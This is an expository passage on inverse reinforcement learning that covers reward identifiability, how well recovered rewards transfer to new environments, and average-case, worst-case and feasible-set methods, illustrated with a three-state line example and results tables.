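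In the hardest test, two legs of a simulated four-legged robot were disabled. An agent trained on the state reward learned a new gait and scored 130.3, while a policy copied from the intact robot scored −58.8. Both were far below the 315.5 scored by an agent trained on the true reward. When the environment didn't change, restricting the reward to states lowered the score on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task. AIRL scored 892 with a state reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward, perhaps because a state reward can't directly penalise effort.

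### What a second environment reveals

If the true reward may depend on actions, assuming that it depends only on states can produce the wrong reward. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover the true reward up to a constant by watching soft-optimal experts who share it but act in two sufficiently different environments or have two different discount factors. They cite the economist Robert Lucas's argument that models fitted to past behaviour fail when a policy change alters people's decisions.

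Reversed controls on the line are different enough. For two rewards to fit a noisy expert in both environments, their difference must be a shaping term in each. Let Φ be the potential on the original line and Ψ the one under reversed controls. Then

γΦ(next state originally) − Φ(s) = γΨ(next state when reversed) − Ψ(s)

must hold for all six state-action pairs. Solving these equations leaves only constant potentials, so the two environments together determine all six rewards up to a constant. An expert who never errs reveals less. Seeing it switch to "left" rules out the advantage function as its reward but leaves every state reward that fitted before.

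*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a general rank condition. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that meeting the condition isn't enough when data is limited. In its example, an expert that prefers state 1 is observed in two environments, each with two states and two actions. Its actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and almost none in the second. The rank condition holds, yet the negative of the true reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1. The example's transitions imply that the expert would stay on 66% of its visits, while an agent trained on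 the negated reward would stay on 36%.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the two environments are. The shaping terms of each environment form a subspace, and principal angles generalise the angle between two lines to such subspaces. The smallest angle is always zero, because constants belong to both, so the second one, θ, matters. If each expert loses at most ε̂ under the recovered reward, an agent trained on it in any other environment loses at most

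ε̂ / ( ησ·sin²(θ/2) )

under the true one, where η and σ depend on the problem and on the bonus for randomness. For the line with normal and reversed controls, θ is about 57°, so the angle multiplies the error by only 4.5.

The other constants can be very large. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains a factor of exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward and τ is the temperature. At γ = 0.9 and R = τ, that factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that these are sufficient conditions for the worst case and may not be tight. The factor grows as the expert becomes more consistent, and the proof doesn't cover an expert with no randomness.

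In the grid experiments, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The recovered reward transferred better when the winds were stronger, which made the two experts' environments differ more. This held both in a grid with a south wind and in a windless grid where each action moved the agent in the direction previously assigned to another, much like the reversed controls.

All these guarantees assume that the new environment has the same states and actions as the old ones. Determining the reward up to a constant is enough in that case, but not in the corridor, where the constant can affect whether the agent should exit.

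### Transfer from a single environment

CR-IRL learns from one environment, which gives weaker guarantees. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a reward learned from one soft-optimal expert transfers to environments whose largest principal angle with the original is small. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separates the possible loss in a new environment into two parts. One shrinks with more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in the training environments, so more demonstrations there don't reduce it.

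In the paper's experiments, each method received 100 demonstrations in random environments with 20 states and five actions, and was then judged by its worst loss of return over 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives that loss multiplied by 100. In the "uniform" set of ten training environments, every pair differed by a similar amount, while in the "arbitrary" set some pairs were much more alike than others.

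| Method | Environments used for training | Loss, uniform set | Loss, arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| IRL | All ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |

IRL from a single environment did worse than behavioural cloning on both sets. In the uniform set, spreading the same 100 demonstrations over ten environments cut the loss by more than four fifths. The single-environment method used a soft-optimal model of the expert and no curvature criterion, so this isn't a direct test of CR-IRL. But CR-IRL also has to choose among rewards that one environment can't tell apart, and its rule for choosing ignores where an agent will use the reward. Lazzati and Metelli call methods that use an arbitrary feasible reward "best-case" methods, because they generalise correctly only if that reward happens to be the expert's.

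## Averaging, guarding against the worst case, or gathering more evidence

An agent in a new environment needs a policy, and a reward is only a means of finding one. A designer can therefore judge each policy against the whole feasible set instead of first picking a reward from it. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they do this. Write J′(π; r) for the expected return of policy π in the new environment under reward r. The policy's loss is the return it gives up compared with the best policy for that reward:

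loss(π; r) = max over all policies π* of J′(π*; r) − J′(π; r).

The designer would like a small loss under the expert's true reward, but knows only that this reward lies somewhere in the feasible set F. There are three substitutes:

- Best case: minimise, over π, the smallest loss(π; r) for any r in F.
- Worst case: minimise, over π, the largest loss(π; r) for any r in F of bounded size.
- Average case: minimise, over π, the integral of w(r)·loss(π; r) over F, where w(r) is a weight attached to each reward.

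Any feasible reward meets the best-case objective, because its own optimal policy has zero loss under it. Lazzati and Metelli place the margin methods of Ng and Russell and of Ratliff and colleagues in a related class, which they call heuristic. These methods choose a reward by a rule instead of arbitrarily, but the justification for the rule mostly applies to imitating the expert in the original setting. The same is true of the curvature criterion.

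### One decision under the three objectives

The wall between states 2 and 3 of the three-state line shows how the objectives differ. The expert always went right when there was no wall. With the wall in place, the agent starts in state 2 and can either stay there or move to state 1 and stay there. Rewards depend only on the state and lie between −1 and 1. Moving earns 9·(R1 − R2) more than staying, because the rewards differ from the next step onward.

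A best-case method may choose either. With (0.8, 0, 1) the agent moves, and with (−1, −0.5, 0) it stays.

A worst-case method evaluates each choice under the feasible reward that would make it lose the most. The expert's behaviour requires R3 ≥ R2 and R1 ≤ 0.1·R2 + 0.9·R3. State 1 can therefore be better than state 2 by up to 1.8, under (0.8, −1, 1), or worse by up to 2, under (−1, 1, 1). An agent that stays in state 2 could lose up to 16.2, and one that moves to state 1 could lose up to 18. It is safer to divide the time between them. An agent that spends 53% of its discounted time after the first step in state 2 and the rest in state 1 loses at most 8.5 under any feasible reward. However, this policy is optimal only if the two states are equally good.

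An average-case method that weights all these rewards equally gives a mean reward of about (−0.29, −0.24, 0.50). Staying is better by 0.45 on average, so the agent stays, even though it risks losing 16.2.

Lazzati and Metelli say that worst-case methods may be too conservative, and that the computation is hard in general because finding the worst reward means maximising a convex function. The rewards also need to be bounded. In an example they construct, every policy has an infinite worst-case loss without a bound, so the objective cannot be used to choose between policies.

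Lazzati and Metelli (2025) had defended the cautious approach earlier that year in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They measure how much performance an application loses because the data leave the reward uncertain, and maximise performance under the worst feasible reward. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles applications that need to assess a preference between two policies, and has guarantees on the number of samples and iterations. Demonstrations alone can easily leave such a preference undetermined. Behind the wall, for example, the advantage of moving over staying ranges from −18 to 16.2.

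### Planning with the mean reward

The average-case objective seems to require a planning problem for every reward in the set, but it needs only one. For a fixed policy, the expected return is linear in the reward, so the average of the returns is the return under the average reward. Taking w to sum to one,

average loss(π) = average of the best returns − J′(π; r̄), where r̄ is the weighted mean of the feasible rewards.

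The first term doesn't depend on π, so minimising the average loss is the same as planning with r̄. This still holds when the agent must keep some cost within a budget.

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, treats the weights w as a prior belief about the expert's reward. Demonstrations from a known optimal policy then only remove the rewards outside the feasible set. Existing methods approximate the mean with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a long sequence of random rewards from the distribution.

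Scale matters again when rewards are averaged. Because the mean is linear, a reward ten times as large as another with the same weight contributes ten times as much to r̄. A prior that allows larger rewards for some kinds of goal than for others will therefore favour those goals, much as the normalisation did under the curvature criterion.

### A uniform prior that isn't neutral

If nothing is known about the expert's goals, the obvious prior is uniform over all reward functions with values between −1 and 1. These functions form a cube with one dimension per state-action pair. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior makes some expert policies more probable than others before any behaviour is observed.

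The proof uses two states, A and B. In A, the agent can stay or move to B, where both available actions keep it in B. When γ is close to 1, staying in A is optimal only if its reward is higher than those of both actions in B. These three rewards are independent uniform draws, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and staying is optimal a third of the time. The uniform prior over the cube therefore gives a probability of one sixth to each deterministic policy that stays in A and one third to each that moves, whereas a neutral prior would give each of the four policies one quarter.

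The three-state line has a similar imbalance. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, "always go right" is optimal for 32% of the reward functions, although it is only one of eight deterministic policies. By symmetry, "always go left" is optimal for another 32%.

This may not be a fault, because state B offers two chances of a high reward, so someone who believed in the uniform prior would expect more experts to move there. Lazzati and Metelli object that the designer has no such belief, and that using the cube adds information nobody has. They also find that the imbalance disappears for an optimal expert when they average over uniformly random transition probabilities, so the imbalance comes from the cube and the particular environment together.

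Their replacement limits the value function V and the advantage function A in place of the reward r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + A(s, a). Turning a pair (V, A) into a reward stretches or shrinks volumes by the factor |det(I − γP)|, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy. On the line, this factor is 0.1 for "always go right", and 0.19 for a policy that goes right in state 1 and left in the other two. Lazzati and Metelli cancel it by letting V range between plus and minus

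C₁·|det(I − γP)|^(−1/S),

where S is the number of states, while each non-expert advantage ranges from −C₂ to 0. With N actions, every deterministic policy then has a set of feasible rewards with the same volume, (2C₁)^S · C₂^(S(N−1)).

The resulting prior depends on the environment in which the expert acted. It is therefore an odd description of what people want, since a driver's goals don't normally change with the layout of the roads. Lazzati and Metelli say they don't assume the expert's reward comes from this prior and use it only as a mathematical tool. They also prove that a prior that is neutral in the expert's environment can be biased in a new one.

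### The closed form

The new prior makes the mean reward easy to calculate. V ranges symmetrically around zero, so it averages to zero. Each non-expert advantage averages to −C₂/2. The mean reward is therefore 0 for the expert's action and −C₂/2 for every other action. After shifting and rescaling, Lazzati and Metelli write it as

- 1 for the expert's action in a state the expert visits,
- 0 for any other action in such a state,
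- 1/N for every action in a state the expert never visits.

The last value arises because each of the N actions is best under an equal share of the possibilities. The formula contains no transition probabilities, so the observer needs only the recorded demonstrations.

For an expert who visits every state on the three-state line, this reward gives 1 for going right and 0 for going left. The table compares it with two solutions of Ng and Russell's linear program, one with rewards on states and a moderate L1 penalty, and the other with rewards on actions, limited to between −1 and 1, and no penalty. The average over states uses the uniform prior between −1 and 1, shifted and rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

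| Rule | Reward | Reversed controls | Wall, starting in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, rewards on states | (0, 0, 1) | Goes to state 3 and stays | No preference |
| Average, rewards on states | (0, 0.06, 1) | Goes to state 3 and stays | Stays in state 2 |
| Margin, rewards on actions | 1 for "right" in state 3, −1 for everything else | Goes back and forth between states 2 and 3 | No preference |
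| Average, rewards on actions | 1 for "right", 0 for "left" | Goes to state 1 and stays | Stays in state 2 |

With rewards on states, averaging and the margin rule nearly agree. Whether rewards are put on states or on actions has a larger effect than which of the two rules is used.

In the last row, the agent repeats the expert's action wherever it now leads, as it did with the advantage function. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this happens in any new environment if a deterministic optimal expert visits every state and the agent faces no constraints. The average-case method is then equivalent to behavioural cloning. The two differ when the agent must obey a cost constraint or enters states that the expert never visited.

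It can behave strangely in those cases too. Suppose the expert starts in state 3 of the line and stays there by going right. The mean reward is 1 for "right" in state 3, 0 for "left" there, and 0.5 for both actions in the other states. On the original line, an agent that starts in state 1 sensibly heads for state 3. With reversed controls, "right" takes the agent from state 3 to state 2, so it collects the reward of 1, returns to state 3 and repeats this. Its value in state 3 is 7.6, compared with 0 for staying there permanently as the expert did.

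For experts who choose with some randomness, the mean rewards are

- log π_E(a|s) for a soft-optimal expert,
- log( π_E(a|s) / max over b of π_E(b|s) ) for a Boltzmann expert.

The first is the "entangled" reward that Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to avoid. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that it can lead to errors in new environments. They argue that Fu and colleagues added assumptions to avoid these errors, whereas this reward minimises the average loss when no further assumptions are available. This argument depends on accepting the prior. A prior centred on some other V would give a shaped version of the reward, and shaping from the old environment can change the best policy in the new one.

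They ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. One expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped, and another chose its actions at random with fixed probabilities. The new environment reversed the four moves, and some versions also barred the agent from certain cells. The researchers compared the resulting policies with a mimic, which matches the expert's frequencies of state-action pairs as closely as the new environment allows. The policies were similar in that both favoured the expert's actions in the states where the expert had taken them. The mimic gave more weight to states the expert visited often, while the mean reward treated all visited states equally. The comparison shows what the method does, but resemblance to a mimic is weak evidence that the agent serves the expert's purpose once the moves are reversed.

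The method needs little data when the expert is deterministic. Suppose the expert visits 100 states and each trajectory has at least a 10% chance of reaching any given one. If the trajectories are long enough, about 76 suffice to recover the mean reward exactly with 95% confidence. The bound for a soft-optimal expert is far larger, because the observer must estimate the logarithms of small probabilities. With 100 states, five actions, a smallest action probability of 5% and an allowed error of 0.1, the bound is about 36 million trajectories. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a typical problem may need many fewer.

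### Grading rewards without choosing one

A method can also return the whole feasible set and leave the choice to the user. Metelli and colleagues proposed this in 2021, and their 2023 paper gave an algorithm for estimating the set. The approach separates what the demonstrations establish from what a selection criterion adds. It is practical in small problems because, according to Lazzati and colleagues, the number of samples needed grows at most with the square of the number of states.

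In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the feasible set can require a number of expert samples proportional to the number of states, which makes large problems harder. This holds even if the expert is deterministic, the observer can ask for its action in any state, and both rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The set also contains infinitely many rewards, so no algorithm can list them all.

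Their alternative, reward compatibility, gives a score to any reward that someone proposes. The score is the expert's suboptimality under that reward:

C(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r),

where J*(r) is the highest possible return and J_E(r) is the expert's. A score of 0 means that the reward is in the feasible set, and higher scores mean that it fits less well.

They illustrate the idea with a person who slightly prefers a muffin to a cake and hates vegetable soup. The true rewards are 1, 0.99 and −1, and the person always eats the muffin. A candidate reward function with 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup scores 0.01, while one with −1, −1 and 1 scores 2. The feasible set excludes both, although the first is almost right.

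The score misses the same thing that the feasible set misses. The third candidate reward function gives 0.99 to the muffin, −1 to the cake and 1 to the soup, and it also scores 0.01. Someone who relied on this reward function would serve soup whenever the muffins ran out.

Degenerate rewards also remain a problem, because the zero reward has a perfect score of 0 and scaling down any reward shrinks its score. On the three-state line, starting from state 1, the reward (0, 0, −1) scores 8.1 and (1, 0, 1) scores 0.9. Dividing the first reward by 100 lowers its score to 0.081, below that of the second, although it still penalises the state the expert chose to stay in. Comparing scores is therefore of little use unless the candidate rewards have similar sizes.

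To compute the score, Lazzati and colleagues developed an algorithm called CATY-IRL:

1. Explore the environment without using the demonstrations or any particular reward, and collect data on its transitions.
2. When someone proposes a reward, estimate the highest possible return from the exploration data.
3. Estimate the expert's return from the demonstrations.
4. Subtract the second estimate from the first and accept the reward if the difference is at most a chosen threshold.

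For problems with H steps per episode and d linear features, the number of exploration episodes is at most of order

(H⁵d/ε²)·(d + log(1/δ)),

up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the allowed error in the score and δ the probability of exceeding it. The number of states doesn't appear. In small tabular problems, the corresponding bound matches a lower limit that holds for every possible algorithm, again up to logarithmic factors. The paper contains no experiments.

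The method is therefore suited to checking a short list of rewards that a designer has written by hand. It can show that a proposed reward conflicts with what the expert did, but the designer still has to choose among the rewards that pass the check.

In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues extend the method to fixed datasets and to experts who make mistakes. If the observer knows that the expert's expected return is between L and U below that of the best policy, the feasible set contains the rewards whose score lies in that range. If L is above zero, this usefully excludes the zero reward, under which every policy has the same return.

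### Evidence from other environments and other demonstrators

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes each data source by the changes to the reward that would leave the data the same, and each use by the changes that would not affect it. If every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the use unaffected, the designer needs no selection criterion for that use. Otherwise, comparing the two sets of changes helps show which additional data would be worth collecting. The analysis covers comparisons between trajectories as well as expert demonstrations.

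Amin and Singh proposed in 2016 to resolve the ambiguity by watching the expert in several environments. How much this helps depends on which environments the observer chooses. On the three-state line, reversing the controls ruled out no state rewards for a consistent expert, but watching the same expert start in state 2 behind the wall rules out many. If the rewards are non-negative and sum to one, the original demonstrations leave 32% of the candidates. The expert's decision in state 2 cuts this by about half, to 17% if the expert stays there and 16% if the expert moves to state 1. The best-case, worst-case and average-case methods gave different results for this same decision.

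Imperfect experts can also supply evidence if the observer knows roughly how imperfect they are. Poiani and colleagues studied demonstrators whose loss stays below a known limit in 2024. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* summarises their result as showing that data from these demonstrators shrink the feasible set when an optimal demonstrator is also available.

For example, suppose a second person on the line always goes left, starting in state 1, and the observer knows that this costs at most 1 in total return. The best policy goes right, so

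(R1 + 0.9·R2 + 8.1·R3) − 10·R1 ≤ 1.

Only 4% of the original candidates satisfy both this and the first expert's constraints. The second person behaves very differently from the first but loses little, so state 1 must be nearly as good as state 3. This rules out the margin solution (0, 0, 1), under which going left would lose 8.1. Evidence of this kind directly measures the loss from deviating, which margin and curvature criteria have to assume, and a small loss rules out the rewards under which deviating loses the most.

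### Several imperfect demonstrators and no optimal one

The same idea can work when nobody demonstrates the task perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives each demonstrator k a declared limit εₖ on its loss, and keeps only the rewards that satisfy

J*(r) − J_k(r) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. The paper proves that the set strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator spends a large enough share of its time, relative to its declared loss, on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited.

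Two further theorems bound how badly the truly optimal policy could do under a reward in the remaining set. The first requires some mixture of the demonstrators to come close to optimal behaviour. The second can apply even when all of them are poor, as long as their mistakes differ enough that, for every reward that would make the optimal policy look bad, some demonstrator's declared limit rules that reward out. Both theorems assume that the demonstrators declare their limits honestly, because the constraints can remove the true reward if someone declares too small a loss.

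The researchers tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew how to use some of the portals and ignored the rest. They compared the method with a maximum entropy model, which tends to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often. The table gives the loss (lower is better) of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 maps.

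| Demonstrators | Method | With one demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are more striking because no demonstrator there ever became good at the task. Most demonstrators ignored any given portal, so a model that learns from frequencies kept treating the long way round as the preferred route. The feasible-set method needs only one demonstrator who uses the portal and a known limit on that demonstrator's overall loss.

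A second experiment used a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators used a different tool correctly and made dummy calls for the others. With one demonstrator, the trained model preferred a fully correct answer to one with at most one faulty call 64% of the time. This rose to 75% with all five demonstrators, while the maximum entropy model averaged 32%, worse than chance.

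Shrinking the set doesn't remove the need to choose. A constant reward satisfies all the constraints, so the researchers add a rule of their own. They take a baseline policy that is clearly worse than the demonstrators, such as uniformly random behaviour or, when fine-tuning a language model, the pretrained model they start from. They then pick the feasible reward that maximises

average return of the demonstrators − return of the baseline.

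This is a margin rule that uses one fixed rival instead of Abbeel and Ng's growing list. They also suggest penalising rewards that make unvisited state-action pairs look optimal, which is similar to how CR-IRL gives such pairs low rewards.

The chosen reward now depends on the evidence as well as on the preference for a large margin. On the three-state line, with rewards that are non-negative and sum to one, using only the first expert and a random baseline gives (0, 0, 1). Adding the second person, who always moves left and loses at most 1 in reward by doing so, changes the result to (0.71, 0, 1), rescaled so that the highest reward is 1. Behind the wall, an agent with this reward walks from state 2 to state 1, whereas the earlier agent had no preference.

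Under the new reward, the second person loses exactly 1, the most the declared limit allows. If the limit were 2, the rule would return (0.55, 0, 1). The researchers concede that such limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs on validation data.
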